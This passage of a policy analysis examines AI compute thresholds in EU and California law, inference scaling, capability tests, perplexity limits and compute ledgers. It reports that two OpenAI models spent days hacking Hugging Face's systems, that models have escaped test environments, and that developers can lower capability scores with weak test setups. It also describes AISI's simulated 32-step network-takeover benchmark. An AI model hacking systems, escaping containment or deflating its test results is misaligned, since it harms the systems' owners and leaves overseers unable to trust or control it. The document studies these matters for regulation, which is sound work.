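AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that a model has to take over in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. Over the same 18 months, the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models therefore improved results much more than a tenfold increase in tokens did, although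 this comparison can't separate the effect of training compute from that of better training methods.

The US standards agency NIST ran the same attack with a limit of 100 million tokens. The strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average, the Chinese open model Kimi K3 reached step 17, and GLM-5.2, another open model, reached step 11. Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If it succeeds 10% of the time, 22 attempts would give an attacker about a 90% chance of at least one success and would use at most 2.2 billion tokens. That success rate is a very rough estimate, though, because it comes from only ten attempts. AISI also notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders. On a real network, defenders might notice the failed attempts.

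McFadyen and colleagues ran models on these cyber tasks and five other benchmarks, most of them with much larger token budgets than usual. They counted a model as still improving if its score was rising by at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens when it reached the limit.

| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Average gain | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 short hacking tasks | Up to 50 million | Not calculated | All 10 |
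| The Last Ones | Up to 100 million | Not calculated | 3 of 5 |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points | All 6 |
| FrontierMath (12 very hard mathematics problems) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points | 1 or 2 of 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points | Some |
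| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points | None |

The gain on TerminalBench looks small partly because its usual budget was already close to the limit. Newer models generally solved harder tasks at large budgets and solved them more reliably, so a test with a small budget understates their capability more than that of older models. Newer models also gained less from splitting a budget among ten attempts, because they could do more with one long attempt.

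None of the seven benchmarks covers biological weapons. HealthBench is the closest, and extra tokens barely changed its scores. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that inference helps most when a model can search, use tools and check its own work, while HealthBench may depend more on knowledge gained in training. If advice about pathogens works the same way, training compute would be a better guide to biological risks than to cyber risks. But one medical benchmark is weak evidence for this, and planning months of laboratory work may be more like a long hacking task.

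### Gains from outside the model

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue that rules centred on the model work less well as more progress comes from "non-model gains", which include gains from inference. They cite recursive self-aggregation, a method in which a model repeatedly combines its own draft answers. It let Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, perform as well as OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting. They also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

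The Qwen result is more striking, but the small model was also newer, so better training probably explains some of its success. The DeepSeek result needed much less extra inference. By Ord's rule of thumb, using 2.5 times as many tokens improves a model about as much as using 1.9 times as much training compute. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore match one trained with 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold, if its users paid for the extra tokens.

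Two results on particular benchmarks show that a well-run smaller model can beat a larger one whose developer runs it less carefully or with fewer tokens. They don't contradict Ruiloba Portilla's finding, which is about the best models in each group. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same possibility on difficult reasoning tasks and warns that the gain depends on the task and on how the model searches for and checks answers.

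Goemans and colleagues use the term "systems gain" for improvements from the software around a model, such as tools, elaborate prompts and arrangements of several agents. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex hacking system around Anthropic's Claude Code. Building such a system takes skill and some inference compute, but far less compute than pretraining. Once somebody publishes the design, anyone can copy it and use it with a model that no threshold covers.

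Asset gain comes from giving the model something its developer didn't have, such as classified data on pathogens or specialised military hardware. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data sets improved performance by the same amount as using 1,000 times more pretraining compute. Few people hold such assets, and most of them work for governments, so asset gain is a narrower problem for training compute thresholds than inference is.

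According to the paper, better models still matter and make the elaborate systems around them more effective. It treats rules for models as needing supplements rather than replacement. As in Ruiloba Portilla's results, a larger model can benefit from the same tools as a smaller one, so these gains change what a model below the threshold can do more than they change which model is best.

### One task compared with a whole service

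Adding inference compute to the training total does not fix the threshold, because of how many operations each kind of use takes. At two operations per active parameter, a model with 2 × 10^11 active parameters uses about 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token.

MirrorCode, a test from Epoch AI, asks a model to rebuild an existing program from scratch. AISI reports that one model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. At 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, a billion tokens take 4 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 280 GPU-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation, which costs about $560 at $2 an hour. A user would have to run 25,000 such jobs to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and 250,000 to reach 10^26 FLOP.

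The real figure is probably lower, because an agent's token total usually includes text it rereads at every step. Liu and colleagues counted these repeated tokens in their budgets, although storing the earlier calculations can avoid most of the repeated work.

A popular chatbot with the same number of active parameters and 300 million daily users, each using 100,000 tokens a day, would process 3 × 10^13 tokens a day, which takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. It would pass the EU's threshold before the end of the first day and 10^26 FLOP in about eight days. A much weaker chatbot with a tenth as many active parameters and the same traffic would reach 10^26 FLOP in 83 days.

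| Use | Tokens | FLOP | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hacking attempt at AISI's 100-million-token limit | 10^8 | 4 × 10^19 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| One very long programming task | 10^9 | 4 × 10^20 | 1 in 250,000 |
| 1,000 very long hacking tasks | 10^12 | 4 × 10^23 | 1 in 250 |
| Popular chatbot for one day | 3 × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 12% |
| Popular chatbot for 30 days | 9 × 10^14 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 360% |

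A raw total of inference compute would therefore measure how widely a model is used. A threshold based on it would cover any popular chatbot within weeks, however harmless, and miss a group that ran a capable model on 1,000 long attacks. Raising the threshold wouldn't help, because the harmless use takes far more compute than the dangerous use.

Counting the inference used for each task would separate a long attack from ordinary chat, but a user could avoid a limit by dividing a task among several sessions. Liu and colleagues found that dividing a large budget sometimes gives better results, so an attacker might avoid the limit without getting worse results. A legitimate company rebuilding old software would also use as many tokens as a hacker.

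In the Forethought essay, Ord also argues that training thresholds aim to regulate dangerous objects, whereas a threshold that included inference would depend on how people use them. A developer can't know in advance how long each customer will run the model. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, nobody knows the total inference compute, because users run copies on their own machines or on chips rented from many providers.

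## Which models the thresholds catch in 2026

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some took considerably less, and the models under 10^26 include ones that advanced the frontier of AI capability, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP therefore misses most of Anthropic's models from that year. AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing even this much would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage.

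### What Anthropic's figure covers

McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and did not explain how Anthropic counts compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, relays a follow-up post in which McCandlish said the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. That settles the most obvious doubt about the figure, since reinforcement learning can now use as much compute as pretraining.

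Other counting choices could still move a model across the threshold. Suppose pretraining and post-training a model took 7 × 10^25 FLOP, and another model used 4 × 10^25 FLOP to write private training data for it. The European Commission would count 1.1 × 10^26. A developer in California could argue that the total is 7 × 10^25, because SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data.

McCandlish said "most", so Anthropic has probably trained at least one model above 10^26 FLOP. That would make it a frontier developer under SB 53, and it has enough revenue for the heavier duties. But it must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a frontier model, so it would not need one for a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, however capable. A rival that used the same methods but never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP would have no duties under the three state laws.

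The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers more of these models. McCandlish expects a threshold at that level to bring in more Claude models, which implies that some of them took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP to train.

### Estimates for other models

David Sacks, who advised the Trump administration on AI, gave a much higher figure on 30 November, saying that leading frontier models take about 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Training at that scale would take 700 million GPU-hours on H100 chips at 40% utilisation, or $1.4 billion at $2 an hour. A company that spends almost $10 billion a quarter on compute, as Anthropic does, could afford it. Sacks may be describing the few largest models and McCandlish the typical release, so both could be right.

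Epoch AI independently estimates training compute by adding up pretraining and post-training compute without weighting either, and it leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data. Its totals can therefore be lower than those calculated under the Commission's rules. A company's newest flagship model may not be the one it trained with the most compute. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model released about six months earlier.

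Developers of open-weight models sometimes publish enough to calculate training compute. Moonshot reported 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens for Kimi K2, released in 2025. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, less than a third of the EU's threshold. Meta used more than ten times as much in 2024 for Llama 3.1 405B, a less capable model.

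For closed models, outsiders have to guess both numbers in the formula. Vladimir_Nesov, a participant in the LessWrong thread, had assumed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and about 120 training tokens for each of them. That gives 7.8 × 10^13 tokens and 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After McCandlish's post, Nesov revised the guess to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens each, or 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The two guesses are on opposite sides of the American threshold, and no public record could have shown which was closer.

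| Model | Estimated training compute | Basis | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 3 × 10^24 | Short formula, from Moonshot's figures | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 4.1 × 10^25 | Detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4 models | 7 × 10^25, revised from 3 × 10^26 | Forum guess in the thread by backslashN | Yes | Probably not |
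| Most Claude models of 2026 | Below 10^26 | McCandlish, as reported by IT之家 | Some | No |
| Grok 4 (2025) | About 2 × 10^26 | Ord's figure for reinforcement learning, plus about as much pretraining | Yes | Yes |
| Leading models of 2026 | About 10^27 | Sacks, as reported by EconoTimes | Yes | Yes |

### Why the same compute now buys more

McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, with additional compute playing a smaller part. Researchers often describe this with a quantity called effective compute:

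effective compute = FLOP used × algorithmic efficiency

A new training method that reaches the same loss with a third of the operations is three times as efficient. A legal threshold depends only on the FLOP used, so as training becomes more efficient, models can be more capable before they cross it.

At the nine-month doubling time cited earlier, 5 × 10^24 FLOP today would give a model as much effective compute as 10^26 FLOP did in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order introduced that threshold.

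Progress may have sped up in 2026. In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen text from the company's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

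Scaling laws make this hard to explain by larger training runs alone. In a common form of the law,

loss = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

where C is effective compute, L₀ is the lowest loss a model can reach, and a and b are constants. With steady growth in C, the yearly fall in loss gets smaller over time. For loss to fall seven times as fast, the growth rate of C must rise at least sevenfold. Suppose OpenAI's effective compute had been growing only 2.5-fold a year, about the pace that better algorithms alone would bring. It would then have to grow more than 600-fold a year after February. No company is adding chips that quickly, so some of the fall probably comes from changes that shift the curve itself, such as better data or a new model design. The test text is all code, so training on more code could also produce part of the gain.

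gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, offers a more ordinary explanation. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It fixed the problem with a model code-named Spud, released around March 2026, and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI also had spare computing power, and the five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra left time for a larger run, since outsiders think the biggest runs take three to four months. gw regards this as the explanation that others have to beat, and doesn't claim that it is certainly true.

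gw's explanation is somewhat better news for thresholds. A larger run adds to the FLOP total, so a compute threshold would register at least part of the improvement, and the pace should slow once the company has used up its backlog. The evidence on this is mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator, identified there with METR, who thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

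Pretraining loss also leaves out everything a model learns afterwards. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of the gap to reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore improve a model through more efficient pretraining, reinforcement learning or both while its total training compute stays below a threshold.

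McCandlish expects the effect to grow. AI systems are taking over some of the research into better algorithms, so capabilities could advance faster even if training runs stop getting much bigger. McCandlish still calls compute an important foundation of AI development, but wants regulation to take into account what models can do and how much AI speeds up research, as well as the size of single training runs.

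### The 2025 forecast of model counts

In 2025, the usual worry about fixed thresholds was that they would soon cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many models would pass each threshold by the end of 2028. They started with the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assigned 40% of it in 2025 and 2026 to training models that developers release. They gave each year's largest model between 5% and 50% of that share and divided the rest among smaller models in the proportions they found in Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023.

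The table gives their median forecasts, with the range they thought 90% likely in brackets. The first three rows count every model released by the end of the year, while the last row counts only models released during the year.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
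| More than 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

In April 2025 Epoch AI's data contained about 30 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. Kumar and Manning's method gave ranges for 2020 to 2023 that always contained the true counts, but they had fitted it to data from those years. The 2024 result is a better test. The method gave 23 models above 10^25, and Epoch AI had found 24.

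McCandlish's disclosure suggests that the 2026 forecast for 10^26 may be too high. The medians imply about 17 new models above that threshold, but one of the biggest developers kept most of its releases below it. Kumar and Manning projected how developers would divide their compute but did not allow for developers choosing smaller runs because better methods make larger ones unnecessary. Other choices may have made their counts too low, since they used only a database of notable models and left out companies that modify someone else's model.

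These counts also don't directly show how many models a law covers. The EU's rules don't apply to models available only in other jurisdictions, such as China, and it was unclear in 2025 whether image and video generators would count as general-purpose AI.

The last row of the table shows the main advantage of a relative threshold, which is that it gives the regulator a steady workload. In Kumar and Manning's data, each tenfold range of model sizes receives about ten times as much of a year's total training compute as the range below it. Each model in the higher range also uses about ten times as much compute, so every range contains about the same number of models, roughly 15 a year. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would therefore cover roughly 15 models a year, in line with the 10 to 20 advanced models that Erben and colleagues want a threshold to capture.

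Algorithmic progress makes a relative threshold go out of date even faster than a fixed one. If the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year, so does the threshold, while the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 2.5. If a model is trained with exactly the threshold amount of compute in January, a model of the same ability would need only about one-eleventh of the threshold a year later. This is a serious problem if the purpose is to catch every model that can help someone build a weapon, but not if it is to watch only the leading models.

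A relative threshold would not necessarily have caught the Claude models either. If Sacks is right that the largest run is about 10^27 FLOP, a threshold at a tenth of that would be 10^26, the same as California's. If the largest run took 3 × 10^26, the threshold would be 3 × 10^25 and would probably cover many of the Claude models. The regulator would have to know the size of the largest run in the world, which companies keep secret.

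### The Hugging Face incident and California's review

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, spent several days hacking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said this one did not meet the law's "reporting threshold".

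McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving the incident outside the rules. That can be the whole explanation only if both OpenAI models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident may also have excluded it. Three of the definition's four categories require death, bodily injury or actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that injured nobody could easily fall outside all four, even if the models took 10^27 FLOP to train.

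Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would help only if the first explanation is right, and the second would require a broader definition of an incident. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Pho that Governor Newsom had made a mistake by vetoing SB 1047 and signing a narrower law. But SB 1047 also applied only to models above 10^26, so its veto can't explain the gap if the problem was compute.

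Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend changes, and the state published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents it as a response to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments. Its recommendations would go well beyond the transparency rules in SB 53:

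- the state would set baseline standards, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment;
- companies would have to report more kinds of incidents and prove that they can shut their models down, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency;
- the state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

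The announcement says the baseline standards would apply to "all AI companies". Read literally, that would include developers whose models never reach 10^26, and even those that train no large models. Broad coverage would fix the problem McCandlish describes, but would also remove the first filter that Heim and Koessler designed to keep small developers out of expensive procedures. If the legislature wants to make independent testing compulsory, it will probably need some measure of size or capability to decide who must pay for it.

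Lawmakers could act soon. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would work with the legislature from January to carry out the recommendations. The Department of Technology's first yearly recommendation on SB 53's definitions is also due in January.

### The proposal to start at 10^25

When Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, it called 10^26 operations a starting point for regulation. Since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish's main reason is that a 10^26 threshold can miss capable models, as Anthropic's own releases show.

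Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the end of 2026 are 77 models above 10^25 and 24 above 10^26, so lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would cover about 53 more, before any exemption for smaller companies. Many of these would be older or less capable models. Erben and colleagues gave this reason in 2025 for raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26.

The effect of a tenfold cut would also fade. If algorithms double in efficiency every nine months, then in about two and a half years a model trained with 10^25 operations will be as capable as one trained with 10^26 today. This would happen sooner if the acceleration in OpenAI's data reflects lasting progress.

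Sacks objects that the 10^25 threshold is about 100 times below the compute used for leading models. Developers of much weaker systems would have to follow rules meant for the most advanced ones, and the fixed costs of compliance would burden small firms and independent developers more than rich laboratories. The rules could therefore help established companies against their competitors.

A threshold of 10^25 with no other condition could catch start-ups, which is a serious objection to it. A run of that size takes about 7 million H100 GPU-hours and costs $14 million at $2 an hour, which a well-funded start-up can pay. The objection is much weaker against Anthropic's proposal, which covers only large developers. If "large" meant the $500 million revenue test in the state laws, a start-up could train at 10^25, or at 10^26, without taking on the heavier duties. Anyone who sells such a model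 in the EU already faces a 10^25 threshold with no revenue test.

The factor of 100 is also open to dispute because it depends on the figure of 10^27, and some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10^26. The proposed threshold is one eighth of the compute for a model at 8 × 10^25.

McCandlish disputes the suspicion that Anthropic wants to burden its rivals. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than other developers, although it can't see their figures. If so, its models are more likely than theirs to fall between the two thresholds, and the change would affect Anthropic more than most, which McCandlish considers reasonable.

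Hashim and colleagues quote the MisAnthropic Statement, whose signatories, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and Nate Soares, a prominent critic of AI development, accuse Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". The charge doesn't depend on any one threshold. The evidence that this proposal is self-serving is mixed, because large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily even when more of their own models are covered.

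The proposal would still miss some capable models. Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and a stronger model built with newer methods could use the same amount. backslashN sees a similar problem for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. A cluster of 5,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in about two months, is much harder to find than one built for 10^27. Nesov replies that the danger depends on how much compute it takes to produce the most harmful abilities. If Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, a company would still need about 10^26 to match it.

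Representative Lori Trahan outlined an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November. Hashim and colleagues report that it would create a federal floor for AI legislation and add recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. One model's training compute is a poor way to decide which companies that category should cover, because a laboratory can speed up its own research with hundreds of experiments that each use far less than 10^25 FLOP.

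## Triggers based on capability or on how compute is used

California could lower the threshold to 10^25 or choose a different measure. Section 22757.14 of California's Business and Professions Code, which requires the yearly review of SB 53's definitions, sets the criteria for choosing one.

Ideally, the test is simple, outsiders can verify the result, and a developer can tell before it trains or deploys a model whether the law will cover it. The state must also hear from academics, companies, the open-source community and government, and follow any federal definition that suits the law's purposes.

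| Trigger | Can a developer tell early? | Is it simple? | Can outsiders check it? | Rented chips | Continual training | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | Usually, from its plans | Yes, apart from what to count | Partly, from cloud bills | Cloud provider has records | Total rises slowly with each update | Mostly ignored |
| Score on ability tests | Only once a model exists | Fairly | Yes, with access to the model | No effect | Needs repeated tests | Included, up to the test's budget |
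| Perplexity (how well a model predicts text) | During pretraining | Yes, if everyone uses the same text | Only with access to the pretrained model | No effect | Misses most reinforcement learning | Ignored |
| Ledger of compute use | Roughly, from its budget | No | Yes, with an auditor | Cloud bills can confirm the total | Included as it happens | Included, by purpose |
| Combined training and inference score | Only if the law fixes the inference | No | Poorly | No effect on the score | As for training compute | Included, with a disputed weight |
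| Separate post-training limit | Yes | Fairly | Poorly if the limit is low | Small orders attract no attention | Includes every update | Mostly ignored |

### Capability tests

A capability trigger applies once a model can do something the law specifies, regardless of its training compute. Lawmakers have to choose the tasks, the passing score and the resources the model gets during the test. For example, a rule could cover any model that solves at least half of 100 hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Better training algorithms wouldn't make this threshold outdated, because a model that needed less compute to reach the same ability would still pass the test.

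A single public benchmark becomes less useful as scores approach the maximum, though. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on the MMLU exam in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so an honest score can't go much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU results. A law based on MMLU could no longer distinguish the best models from those of 2024.

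Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, which can keep rising after individual tests reach their limits. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the US government use such an index and include some private benchmarks that companies can't train for. Government staff or outside testers would also run the benchmarks on companies' unreleased models. The scores are meant mainly to show whether other limits on AI development are working, but a law could also use them as a trigger.

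A general capability index is only a rough guide to any particular danger, since a model that specialises in biology might score poorly overall. The strongest models are also getting harder to test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from METR, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming more difficult to measure.

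Test results also depend on how much inference the tester allows. In AISI's tests, raising the token budget increased the length of tasks that the best models could reliably complete from about 2 hours of human work to 14. A law covering models that can do eight-hour tasks this reliably would therefore cover the same model if it were tested with the larger budget but not the smaller one.

Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers ask what a person with given resources could get from a model in a given time, rather than look for the model's absolute limit. A law could likewise set a budget, such as $1,000 per task. Testing 100 tasks would then cost up to $100,000, compared with roughly $14 million for a run of 10^25 operations. But a budget in dollars buys more tokens as prices fall, so an old model could cross the threshold without any change to its parameters. A budget in tokens would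 avoid that problem but could gradually fall behind what attackers can afford.

Even with a large budget, developers can't anticipate every tool that other people will build around a model. Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers retest released models when someone publishes a new technique, and watch public rankings of AI agents for signs of one.

Capability test results arrive later than a compute estimate. A developer that finishes testing before release learns whether the law covers it before deploying the model, but not before training it. That is too late for the risks of theft and internal use before release, although testing saved copies during training would give earlier warning.

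Chance matters near the passing score. A model that would solve 45% of such tasks on average has about an 18% chance of solving at least 50 out of 100. Developers also have a reason to want a low score, because it would exempt them from the law's duties. A company could lower its model's score without falsifying anything by using weak tools or allowing few attempts.

Outside testers would reduce this problem. A regulator can buy access to a released model and test it without seeing the developer's records, but it needs those records to check training compute. Released models usually refuse harmful requests, so the regulator would need a version without those safeguards to see what the model can do. For an unreleased model, it would depend entirely on the developer for access.

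Capability tests work fairly well when developers rent chips or continue training a model. A model's score doesn't depend on who owned the chips, and the developer can test each significant update. In the earlier example of a company spending $4.2 million a month on updates, a $100,000 test would add about 2% to the cost.

This would become harder if models kept learning while people used them. Goemans and colleagues warn that such a model could drift into unsafe behaviour after passing its tests, for example by losing some of its safety training. Most current language models keep the same parameters between updates, partly because learning new tasks tends to make them worse at old ones.

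Lifland and colleagues also propose letting companies use a model to automate AI research only after a fixed time, perhaps nine months, has passed since its training ended. This rule needs no capability test, and an outsider could check a date much more easily than an ability, but the rule would have to specify whether each monthly update restarts the nine months.

The paper's preferred rule is a limit on risk itself, such as a 1% chance per month of causing an existential catastrophe, with independent assessors estimating the risk. Unlike a capability trigger, this would give companies credit for making a capable model safer. The paper admits that such estimates are subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse the system.

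### Perplexity as a limit

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They proposed measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

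Suppose a model reads a sentence one word at a time and, before each word, gives a probability to everything that could come next. The probabilities it gave to the four words that actually came next were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, which multiply to 1/256. For n words, the formula is:

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Here the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model might have given the same words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, and its perplexity would be about 2.4.

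Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which is the pretraining loss. With natural logarithms, the two models in the example score 1.39 and 0.87. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. According to OpenAI, a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and the company expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

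The idea of using perplexity came from OpenAI's chief scientist. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large collection of text, and that most other methods only harness that intelligence.

Perplexity has a clear advantage over a compute threshold because it falls when a developer finds a more efficient pretraining method, even if the number of operations stays the same. A METR commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks this makes perplexity much better than compute alone, but isn't sure it is the right measure for slowing AI development.

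A developer can watch the loss during pretraining and stop before it reaches a limit, but it is harder to predict months ahead when a model will reach that limit. At the rate Cotra and Denain found for 2022 to early 2026, OpenAI would take about two years and nine months to go from 0.76 to 0.70. At the faster rate they found for the period since February 2026, it would take less than five months.

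OpenAI's proposal leaves out most of what a law would need. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Altman and Brockman say only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Choosing a number would be hard because nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks in Mowshowitz's post.

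Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool and can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, explains the drawbacks and gives figures for several models.

The first drawback is the one already mentioned, that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's models varied even more:

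| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. Perplexity also doesn't reflect gains from inference because, as OpenAI acknowledges, letting a model reason at length before answering doesn't lower its perplexity.

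Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change the figure through the way they set up training or format the test text. Differences in how models divide text into tokens can also make comparisons misleading. Suppose one model reads a 1,000-character passage as 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.2, for a total of 240, and another reads it as 250 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, for a total of 250. The second model has a lower loss per token, but the first predicted the passage better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would correct this error but wouldn't prevent the manipulation Kaplan describes.

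Third, a limit on loss would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Anthropic thinks could be more dangerous. According to Lorica, Anthropic also worries that companies waiting at the limit could use the time to find better ways to train, and might then make a sudden jump when the limit changed.

OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare how quickly their figures fell but not the figures themselves. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's test set is small and that Toby Ord worries the recent acceleration may come from how OpenAI measured it. A regulator could write a common test and keep it secret so that nobody trained on it. The regulator would still need access to the pretrained model before reinforcement learning, which companies rarely release.

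Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would cover far more of what people worry about, but a company would find it much harder to predict whether it would cross a line.

### Ledgers of compute use

A ledger records how a company uses all its chips, instead of counting the operations used to train one model. Dean and Larsen (2026) designed one in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* to verify agreements in which AI companies slow down by moving compute from research to serving customers.

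Each company would log its GPU-hours with the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. The log would separate research and development, inference for customers, internal inference, and monitoring. Research entries would include the code and data, and link to any other jobs or AI agents the work started. Inference entries would show which model ran, how many tokens it processed and whether the output was later used in training. The company would also keep transcripts, except where it had promised not to retain customers' data.

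The company would then convert the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, and sort the work using both AI classification and human judgement. Any compute that makes models more capable would count as capabilities research, even if it also improved safety. This includes training, experiments, writing training data and the inference that researchers use in this work. The company would estimate idle compute separately.

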